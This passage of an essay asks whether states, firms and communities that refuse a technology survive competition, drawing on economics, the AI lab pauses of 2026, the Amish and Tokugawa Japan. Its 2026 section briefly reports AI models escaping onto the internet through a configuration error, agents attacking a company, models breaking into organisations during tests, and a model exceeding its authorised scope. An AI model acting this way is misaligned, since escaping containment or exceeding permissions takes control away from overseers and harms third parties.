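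The objection is strong for recent decades but weaker for earlier ones. Europeans who respected each other's sovereignty conquered much of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century. The fall in the number of political units over still longer periods is also evidence for selection. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro guessed that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, and it now has about 200. That is an average decline of 0.27 percent a year for three thousand years, though the starting figure is very rough and many units merged by marriage, treaty or consent. States that now accept their rivals' right to exist may also not do so for centuries to come.

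Even when states conquered others, better weapons may not have been the reason. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman disputes the belief that superior armies explain European expansion between about 1500 and 1800. The Portuguese in Asia and the slave traders in West Africa depended on local allies and the tolerance of local rulers. Morocco destroyed a Portuguese army in 1578, and Omani forces took Mombasa from Portugal in 1698. Sharman also doubts that states could learn reliably from war. Wars are infrequent and victory has many causes, so a government that copies the winner can easily copy the wrong thing. His evidence is less relevant to the nineteenth century, when steamships, rifles and quinine gave Europeans new advantages.

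### Refusing only one technology

Waltz's claim concerns a state's whole capacity to defend itself, and a state that refuses one technology gives up only part of that capacity. Suppose that Lowland needs three times Upland's strength to conquer it, and that the two would be equally strong if both had engines. If banning engines reduces Upland's strength by a fifth, Lowland's advantage is only 1.25 to 1. If Lowland is already twice as strong for other reasons, the same ban raises the ratio to 2.5 to 1, and Upland is still safe. But a ban that reduced Upland's strength by a third would raise the ratio to 3 to 1, enough for Lowland to conquer it. The same ban can therefore be harmless to a strong state but lead to the conquest of a weak one, and a state that is weakening for unrelated reasons may eventually be unable to defend itself without lifting a ban it has kept for generations.

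Upland can also make up the loss with allies, fortifications or spending on permitted weapons. Similarly, in Milner and Solstad's model, foreign competition puts no pressure on a government to adopt a technology that doesn't improve its country's chances in a dispute. Human cloning meets this condition for now, but railways in the 1850s did not, because they carried troops as well as goods.

Waltz's argument is therefore most persuasive for a state that refuses a technology on which all its military and economic strength depends, has a strong neighbour, and can find no ally or substitute. Even such a state would be more likely to repeal its ban, lose a province or fall in rank than to disappear, at least as long as state deaths remain as rare as they have been since 1945. A ban that weakens the military only slightly could last a very long time, and the main threat to it would be a government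 that overestimates the danger and repeals it unnecessarily.

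## Firms that hold back, and the AI developers of 2026

Waltz's idea of selection came from the economists Alchian and Enke, who were writing about firms. About half of new American businesses close within five years, or roughly 13 percent a year, which is some twenty times the rate at which states disappeared before 1945. So if competition selects against restraint anywhere, it should do so among firms.

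### Whether markets remove firms that hold back

Alchian claimed only that a firm survives if it makes a profit, however it came to do so. Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He wrote that managers may decide by calculation, habit or whim, but a firm whose decisions come close to maximising profit will gain resources and expand, while other firms will shrink unless outsiders keep funding them. On Friedman's version, a firm that refuses a profitable technology is heading for failure even while it still makes a profit.

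Sidney Winter challenged this reasoning in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). The argument holds only if profitable firms expand at the expense of the others, but their owners may prefer to spend the profits. It also requires firms to have lasting habits, because a firm that maximises profit by luck this year may not do so next year. Selection can favour only firms that exist, so if every baker in a town closes on Sundays, none is at a disadvantage until a baker arrives who opens on Sundays. New firms also keep entering with habits of their own, so a market may always contain some that don't maximise profit.

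Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson tested what markets select for in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). Most studies measure a plant's productivity in dollars of sales per unit of input, which combines its efficiency with the price it can charge. Foster and colleagues separated the two using American census records from 1977 to 1997 that gave physical quantities as well as sales for eleven simple products, such as concrete, sugar and plywood. Plants with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices (the correlation was −0.54).

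Both efficiency and demand helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more. A plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity was about one percentage point less likely to close before the next census, five years later. A plant equally far above average in demand (how much it could sell at a given price) was roughly five points less likely to close. So markets select for profitability, and an inefficient firm can be profitable if enough customers want to buy from it.

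That helps a furniture maker who refuses machine tools and sells to people who like handmade chairs. It helps much less when customers want to buy the refused technology itself, as they do from a company that sells AI.

### How a restrainer stays in business

A firm that refuses a technology can stay in business as long as

profit margin + premium for caution > extra cost of refusal

where the margin is what the firm would earn on each sale, after paying for its capital, if it used the technology. Suppose that a firm with a margin of 15 cents on the dollar adds 10 cents to its costs by refusing a new machine. It survives with 5 cents to spare. Under perfect competition the margin would be zero, and the same refusal would ruin the firm unless customers paid for it. Market power therefore buys room for restraint, but the room can shrink, because rivals with the machine can afford to cut their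 prices.

Patient owners also help, because they can accept a low return for decades. If they control the votes, they can stop anyone from buying the firm and reversing its policy. A foundation holds about 77 percent of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk with only about 28 percent of the shares. This kind of ownership protects a firm from impatient shareholders, but the firm can still run out of cash.

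IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition shows that a diversified company can give up a product without losing much. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. The start-up Clearview AI kept selling its own system to police forces. IBM suffered no visible harm, because the product was a tiny part of its business. But in 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM denied that this broke its promise.

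### A race between careful and careless teams

Some markets offer one very large prize to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the development of powerful AI as a race of this kind. Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of x − s wins. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

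A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each faces the same trade. Giving up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. It also makes the team's own wins more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance at

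s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1.

Take five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. Safety settles at 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains half a percentage point in its chance of winning, worth 0.002 to it, and loses exactly 0.002 in extra danger. With two teams, safety stays at 1. The chance of disaster in these cases also depends on what the teams know:

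| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the runner-up. With enmity (e) at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3. Less enmity reduces the risk a good deal. If e falls to 0.5, the three figures for five teams drop to 20, 44 and 45 percent. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it reduces the risk slightly if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

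The same equations show what happens to a team that takes full precautions regardless of its rivals. Suppose one team does this secretly in the five-team case with no information, while the others stay at 0.4. Its chance of winning falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent, but the risk of disaster falls only from 60 to 58 percent.

If the rivals know about the precautions and believe they will last, they have less reason to cut corners, because one of their competitors is weak. Their safety rises to about 0.48 and the risk of disaster falls to about 50 percent, the same as if the careful team had quit. The careful team's chance of winning is still only about 4 percent. In this model, most of the benefit of one team's caution comes from its effect on the others, so a pledge that rivals doubt does little to reduce the risk.

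The model leaves out a lot. It has one race and one prize, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months, earn money from each and can recover from a bad quarter. It also assumes that precautions never attract customers or staff.

### Pledges with conditions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it confirms the change in risk, announces the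 adjustment and keeps its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

Both clauses make restraint depend on the behaviour or position of rivals, and Anthropic's condition is hard to meet. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A promise to pause only with a large lead gives rivals little assurance in a close race, which is where they seem to need it most under the model. Anthropic is also an example of a restrainer that weakened its pledge early, before any pause had caused it to lose the race.

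Roger Dearnaley defends the change in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He supposes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. On those figures, stopping alone would be a bad bet. But every company can believe that it is the one with the 80 percent chance, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

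Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that the rest of the industry didn't share, but five weeks later Anthropic announced such a slowdown.

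### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between July and September, and Anthropic did so again in November. AI models are first trained on a huge body of text and other data, a stage called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
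| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models due for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins by its models at three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A research model's escape onto the internet |
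| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Internal tests in which it exceeded its authority |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run had stayed on hold until 28 August. Its September pause was broader but did not last longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI resumed training after blocking such access and having teams of agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

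OpenAI came closer to giving something up when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had a finished product and a launch date. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and developing successors, so it gave up only one version of the technology.

Unlike the others, Anthropic's November delay was not forced by an accident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment (making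 models behave as people intend). That is about 2 percent of its roughly 5,300 staff, though presumably a larger share of those who build its most advanced models.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was real. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would risk an employee exposing it. Anthropic has also begun to let in independent evaluators, who could check whether the pause was real.

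### Whether holding back cost anything

Lost revenue is the easiest cost of a pause to look for. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45 percent in the third, when it had paused some training. thezvi attributes the slowdown to disappointing models, customers' dislike of the data-retention rules on one of them, and perhaps the season. He also notes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which had paused more. The comparison gives no sign that pausing hurt sales, but it couldn't have shown much, because a model that a company didn't train in August would not have earned money until months later.

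If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at 45 percent a quarter and the six-week delay pushes the whole path back by six weeks, revenue at any later date will be about 16 percent lower. This gives a rough ceiling on the cost of the delay. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Had it lost 16 percent of that revenue with no saving in costs, it would have lost about $800 million. It held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so such a loss would not threaten it. The true cost is probably smaller, because existing models stay on sale and the company may make up some of the time in later stages of training.

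An AI company in Anthropic's position could withstand a delay of weeks, but refusing to build new models at all would do it much more harm. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Safak. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If the company stopped for good, most of its sales would soon face competition from cheaper products, while its largest bills would still be due.

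Anthropic's owners could not change that arithmetic, although they are unusually free to be patient. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its public purpose against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. The arrangement would protect reckless founders as well as it protects cautious ones.

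Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced, according to ABC News. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so one day's movement in such a volatile share is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Competitive position is harder to judge. In the autumn, thezvi thought Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model available, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. OpenAI may therefore have given up some weeks in first place by shelving GPT-6.1, but nobody outside the company can compare an unreleased model with those on sale. For Anthropic, six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress now would equal about twelve weeks then.

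The published figures don't show whether researchers left either company because of a pause. Amodei believes that caution attracts them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If he is right, recruits and customers make up for part of what a cautious firm loses, and rivals copy its practices.

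The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they want to fit in, and says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued for coordinated pacing partly because it would spare companies from sacrificing commercial advantage.

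### Delays and lasting handicaps

Most of these pauses are delays, so they are only weak evidence about permanent restraint. The pauses between July and September followed the companies' own accidents, so the companies would have spent some of the lost time on repairs regardless of their principles. The August pauses also seem to have overlapped, which limited how much either company could gain on the other.

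A less noticed rule may be a better test because it applies to every new frontier model. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses such a model to help build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If a new model would otherwise arrive every twelve weeks, and the rule delayed each one by the full two weeks, Anthropic would complete six rounds of improvement every 84 weeks while a rival without the rule completed seven. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would make each round take 1.7 to 2.1 times as long as it would with no wait.

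The real effect should be smaller, since staff and older models can keep working during the wait. But if Anthropic kept the rule for several years while its rivals had no such rule, its position would be better evidence of whether a firm can hold back without falling behind than all the pauses of 2026 combined.

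## Absorption through trade, migration and culture

A company or country that holds back on a technology can lose people and customers one at a time while its policy stays the same. This process, called absorption, requires no conquest and, unlike emulation, no decision by anyone in authority. Upland's assembly might keep its ban on engines for centuries while individual Uplanders buy Lowland cloth, move to Lowland's cities or bring up their children as Lowlanders.

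### Buying what a country refuses to make

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) how a country can lose its independence through trade. Any country that trades can threaten to stop. If it did, its partner would lose its gains from the trade and have to pay to find other buyers and suppliers. The more a country gains from trading with a partner, the more power that partner has over it.

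Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Germany often paid more than the world price for its neighbours' crops, so their farmers had trouble selling elsewhere and had good reason to want friendly relations with Germany. Bulgaria joined the German side in 1941, though it also wanted territory.

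The same imbalance would arise between Upland and a much larger Lowland. Suppose trade raises Upland's income from 100 to 125 and Lowland's from 1,000 to 1,010. If the trade stopped, Upland would lose 20 percent of its income and Lowland about 1 percent. If Lowland threatened to stop trading and Upland believed the threat, Upland would be better off making any concession that cost it less than 20 percent of its income. As Lowland's engines improve, its cloth gets cheaper, and Upland would lose more if the trade stopped.

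This power depends only partly on the size of a country's economy. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Much of the difference is presumably due to what each country sells and how easily its customers could buy it elsewhere. Upland would be safer if several rival countries sold engine-made cloth, because no single seller could cut it off.

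A country can restrict the production of a technology while still allowing its use, as most European Union members do with genetically modified crops. The EU has authorised only one such crop for growing, an insect-resistant maize, and in 2015 a majority of member states used a new right to ban growing it in all or part of their territory. But the EU has approved dozens of modified crops for import. European livestock eat roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of it from the Americas, where nearly all soy is genetically modified. Shops don't have to label meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on modified crops.

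This arrangement costs Europe very little. Farming produces a little over 1 percent of the EU's output, so even if modified crops raised farm output by a tenth, the EU would be giving up only about 0.1 percent of its income. But the EU's dependence on imports has weakened its rules once. In 2009 European ports turned away American soy that contained traces of an unapproved modified maize. Feed companies warned of shortages, and in 2011 the EU began to allow such traces in feed, up to 0.1 percent.

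Whether such a compromise makes sense depends on the reason for the ban. Someone who fears that modified plants will spread through European fields can consistently buy feed from Brazil, but a buyer who objects to the technology itself is paying Brazilian farmers to use more of it. Upland would be in a worse position, because it banned engines to protect village life, and cheap Lowland cloth would put its hand-weavers out of work as surely as engines in Upland would. To protect the weavers, the assembly would also have to keep out the cloth, and Uplanders would have to do without the cheaper clothes.

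### Scientists who can leave

An actor that holds back from a technology can also lose the people who would have worked on it. The best-studied case is American research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtained these cells by destroying embryos, and on 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to existing cell lines. Private and state money could still pay for new ones, so this was milder than restraint. But Aaron Levine's *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* notes that the federal government funds most basic biomedical research at American universities.

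*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates what Americans would have produced without the limits by comparing how American and foreign citations to two groups of papers changed after 2001. The first group was core stem-cell papers. The second was early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also a recent breakthrough but that the policy didn't affect.

American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities, who could find other funding, returned almost to their expected level. Output also fell less among Americans who worked with foreign partners, so the recovery relied partly on laboratories in countries with looser rules. Furman and colleagues admit that citations are a noisy measure, but the comparison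 with a similar field makes it unlikely that a general slump in American science caused the fall.

Some scientists did leave. Roger Pedersen moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, shortly before Bush's announcement, after earlier funding rules had forced him to work off campus. He said the alternative was "sitting on my hands for the next few years", according to Times Higher Education's *Chilly climate freezes talent*. In a survey of American scientists that Levine published in 2006, stem cell researchers were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have had a job offer in the past year, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* added that the offers came especially from overseas.

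Many of the stem-cell scientists who received offers stayed in the United States. The addresses on scientists' papers show that changes in the law had a small but noticeable effect on where they moved, and that research shifted towards supportive states. In 2004 Californian voters approved about $3 billion for stem-cell research. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (Levine, 2012), a survey, found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem-cell researchers wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. The United States kept much of its talent because not every state followed the federal policy of restraint. If they all had, scientists who wanted to escape it would have had to emigrate.

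The departure of AI researchers from Europe is harder to interpret than the effect of the stem-cell policy, which changed suddenly and affected a single field. The EU regulates AI but has not given it up, and American companies pay more and own far more computing power. A count of departures can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of pay and computing power.

Emigration can also make a restraining country more united as it shrinks, because opponents of the restraint leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave a failing organisation have less reason to stay and complain. Suppose that 45 of every 100 Uplanders want engines, and 15 of those 45 move to Lowland. Support for engines among the remaining Uplanders falls from 45 to about 35 percent. The ban is then less likely to be repealed, but Upland has fewer people and has probably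 lost many of its best mechanics.

### Using a banned tool from home

People can also escape a ban without moving. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the block later that month after OpenAI responded to them. Italy was regulating the chatbot rather than renouncing it, but for four weeks Italian programmers lacked a tool that their neighbours still had.

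The first estimate of the damage came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared Italian users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with users in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell from roughly 2.4 to 1.2 percent in the first two business days. The paper's summary describes this as a fall of around 50 percent in Italian output, followed by a recovery, but broader measures of output showed no significant change.

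A year later the same two economists replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It followed more than 36,000 users through the first four working days of the ban and found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their output, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty answers had been wasting their time.

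A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks. During the ban, Italian users' productivity was a modest 6.4 percent lower than expected from the comparison with France and Portugal, and it returned to normal afterwards. The loss was 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users, who had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

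The two later studies therefore disagree about beginners. Their different lengths can't fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues find a fall of about 8 percent even in the first week. They count how much each programmer did, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly record whether a programmer did anything on a given day. The studies also define beginners differently. The overall loss was probably between zero and 6 percent.

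Many Italians looked for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above the expected level. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid such tools, so people probably used them mostly on private devices.

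If two countries had equal output and one of them suffered a one-time, permanent loss of 6.4 percent, its share would fall only from 50 to 48 percent. A ban in 2026 would reduce programmers' output by more than this, because they now leave far more of their work to AI, so more people would have reason to evade it. A government that can't stop evasion may end up with cautious companies that obey the ban, a population that depends on a foreign service anyway, and no say in how the supplier runs it.

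### How the Amish keep growing

The Amish are the hardest case for the claim that richer neighbours always absorb a society that refuses their technology. They are Christians of Swiss and German descent who travel by horse and buggy, don't own cars and mostly refuse electricity from the public grid. They live within the world's largest economy, with no border separating them from their neighbours.

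The Amish population of North America grew from 318,390 in 2017 to about 421,200 in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Very few outsiders join the church, but Amish couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of those children join as adults. In the past year the Amish founded 43 settlements and gave up none.

A community of this kind grows when births exceed deaths and departures combined. If nearly all children survive, nearly all members marry and nobody joins from outside, then

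growth per generation = children per couple × fraction who stay ÷ 2

With five children per couple and 85 percent retention, each generation is 2.1 times as large as the one before. If a generation lasts 28 years, the population grows 2.7 percent a year. The actual rate averaged 3.1 percent from 2017 to 2026 but was only 2.5 percent in the last year. The college says that the population doubles about every 20 years, but at the latest rate doubling would take 28 years.

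The size of the next generation, as a multiple of the present one, depends on both numbers:

| Children per couple | 40 percent stay | 60 percent stay | 85 percent stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (about the American average) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

With five children per couple, the Amish could lose 60 percent of every generation without shrinking, while a community with the American birth rate would shrink even if nobody left.

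Europe's first farmers displaced foragers by having more children, but in North America today the Amish, who refuse much modern technology, are multiplying faster than their neighbors. If the Amish kept growing 2.5 percentage points a year faster than other Americans, they would make up a tenth of the combined population in about 180 years. This is not a forecast, since Amish families may get smaller as land becomes scarce. Population share also doesn't measure wealth or political power, of which the Amish have little.

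New settlements help with the shortage of land. The Amish start them to find affordable farmland or work outside farming, to live in isolation, or to get away from a church quarrel. A settlement often begins with a few families. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population in the United States by State and County, 2026* (2026) lists eight settlements in Colorado, the oldest from 2002, with only 1,000 people in total. Some settlements fail. One that Midwestern Amish families helped to organise in Argentina in 2015 eventually dispersed.

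### What keeps members in

Religion alone did not protect the Amish from absorption. The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with its Mennonite neighbours in 1937. In North America, roughly two-thirds of the Amish took the more liberal side in a series of splits that began in the 1860s, and most of their churches later became Mennonite too. Today's Amish descend mainly from the stricter third. Elizabethtown College counts only groups that still use horses and buggies, so a congregation that adopted cars would disappear from its figures. Today's Amish are therefore a selected group, but that group has grown for more than a century.

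Several rules and customs encourage Amish people to stay. They are baptised as adults, usually in their late teens or early twenties, when they promise to obey the church. Other members shun anyone who later breaks that promise, but someone who leaves before baptism can usually still visit home. The Amish speak a German dialect at home, and their schools stop after the eighth grade, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Young people who leave therefore have to look for work without a high school diploma. Members can also expect help with a barn, a business or a hospital bill.

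The rules on technology serve the same purpose. Each district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, decides what to allow, and it often restricts ownership more tightly than use. A family may hire a neighbour to drive them to hospital but may not keep a car, because a car would make it easy for each household to work, shop and make friends far from the others. Many districts allow a shared telephone in a shed but not one in the kitchen. These compromises reduce some of the disadvantages of restraint while keeping neighbours close.

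The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that demanding rules can strengthen a church by driving away half-hearted members who would take more than they give. The Amish fit this pattern fairly well. In the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, the stricter groups have tended to keep more of their young people than the more permissive New Order Amish. But some may stay only because leaving would mean losing their family, so high retention doesn't mean that everyone who stays is content.

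### What the neighbours provide

The Amish refuse military service, but they don't have to defend themselves because the American armed forces protect them. A community of 421,200 pacifists with a hostile army on its border would need some other protection, such as the distance that sheltered the Andamanese. American law also accommodates Amish customs. Since 1965, for example, self-employed Amish have been able to opt out of Social Security, the public pension scheme, if they give up its benefits. A less tolerant government could remove such exemptions.

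The Amish also rely on modern medicine. Families go to ordinary hospitals, and church funds often help pay the bills because most Amish don't buy commercial insurance. In Pennsylvania, a clinic that opened in 1989 uses genetic testing to diagnose inherited diseases that are unusually common among the Amish. The growth formula assumes that nearly all children survive. If a quarter of Amish children died young, as was common before modern medicine, each generation would be 1.6 times as large as the last instead of 2.1 times.

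Amish businesses sell furniture, milk and quilts to outsiders and buy steel, tools and diesel engines that they could not make themselves. In Hirschman's terms they are extremely dependent, since ending this trade would ruin many of them and most Americans would hardly notice. They are safe because nobody wants to use this dependence against them. Their small numbers help, because the country loses almost nothing by letting them live as they like.

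### What a whole country would need

A country that copied the Amish and lost 15 percent of each generation to emigration would need about 2.4 children per couple to maintain its population. Israel is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with a birth rate that high. A country with a lower birth rate would have to keep nearly everyone and attract immigrants who wanted to live under its technology ban.

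A country would also need a replacement for adult baptism, because people are born into a country without choosing its rules. Nor can millions of citizens watch over one another as 30 households can. Amish dissenters leave for the surrounding society, where they can settle without a visa. A country could leave its border open and lose its dissenters, or close it and live with them.

Defence would be the hardest part to copy. The country would need a protector, land that was very hard to invade, or an army that used the technology everyone else had renounced. Such an army would solve the military problem, but a small group of adopters would then hold all the weapons, and everyone else would have to trust them not to take over. Medicine and machinery would pose a similar problem. The country could train its own specialists in forbidden methods, or buy from abroad and give its suppliers the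 power that Hirschman described. The Amish have never faced these choices, because other Americans supply the soldiers, doctors and steel.

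## Isolation and defensive advantage

The Amish can do without soldiers because the country around them has an army and leaves them in peace. An actor that restrains its technology without such a host country needs some other reason for stronger neighbours not to take what it has. Distance may keep attackers away, or a defensive advantage may mean that its land isn't worth the losses needed to seize it. A neighbour that could easily conquer it may also choose to tolerate it.

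Assadi treats distance as a form of defensive advantage, and people protected by a sea feel much the same as people protected by a wall. But these protections end for different reasons, because better ships make a sea easier to cross, better weapons break down a wall, and toleration can end with a change of government.

### Tokugawa Japan

Most English-speaking readers learned the story that Tokugawa Japan gave up firearms, which Dafoe uses as an example, from Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Perrin described how Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543 and Japanese warlords were soon using thousands of them. He argued that after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword and used almost no guns for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews (1979) noted that, in his account, the government never formally banned them. Perrin concluded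 that people can control technology. The reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) doubted that one oddity, in a closed feudal country during a long peace, could prove this.

Historians of Japan have a more basic objection: the Japanese kept their guns. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) collects the evidence. A 1588 decree required peasants to hand over all their weapons, but officials mainly used it to stop them from wearing swords, the mark of a warrior. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major peasant uprising in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639.

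Peasants used these guns against boar and deer. When they rose against their lords, they usually fired the guns only as signals, and the lords in turn avoided shooting at them. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who says that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant in Japan. Without wars, a better gun gave nobody an advantage, so doing without one didn't require restraint.

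Ships are a better example of Tokugawa restraint. In the 1630s the government forbade Japanese people to go abroad, barred the lords from building large ships, and limited European trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki. The government knew that ocean-going ships would have brought wealth and naval power.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond accepted Perrin's story but drew a different lesson. He argued that some European rulers also disliked guns, but a European country that gave them up would soon have lost a war to a neighbour that had kept them. Japan could give them up because it was populous and isolated. The argument still works when applied to Japan's real neglect of ships and artillery instead of its supposed renunciation of guns. About 200 kilometres of sea separate Japan's main islands from Korea, compared with 33 between England and France. Diamond was also right to cite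 population, since eighteenth-century Japan had more people than France and a small country at the same distance would have been much easier to conquer.

Isolation protected Japan for a little over two centuries. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers. Within months the government lifted its ban on large ships. Perry returned with a larger squadron early in 1854 and obtained a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. In 1855 the government opened a naval school with Dutch instructors. The Tokugawa rulers fell in 1868. Their successors introduced conscription, built a modern navy and kept the country independent.

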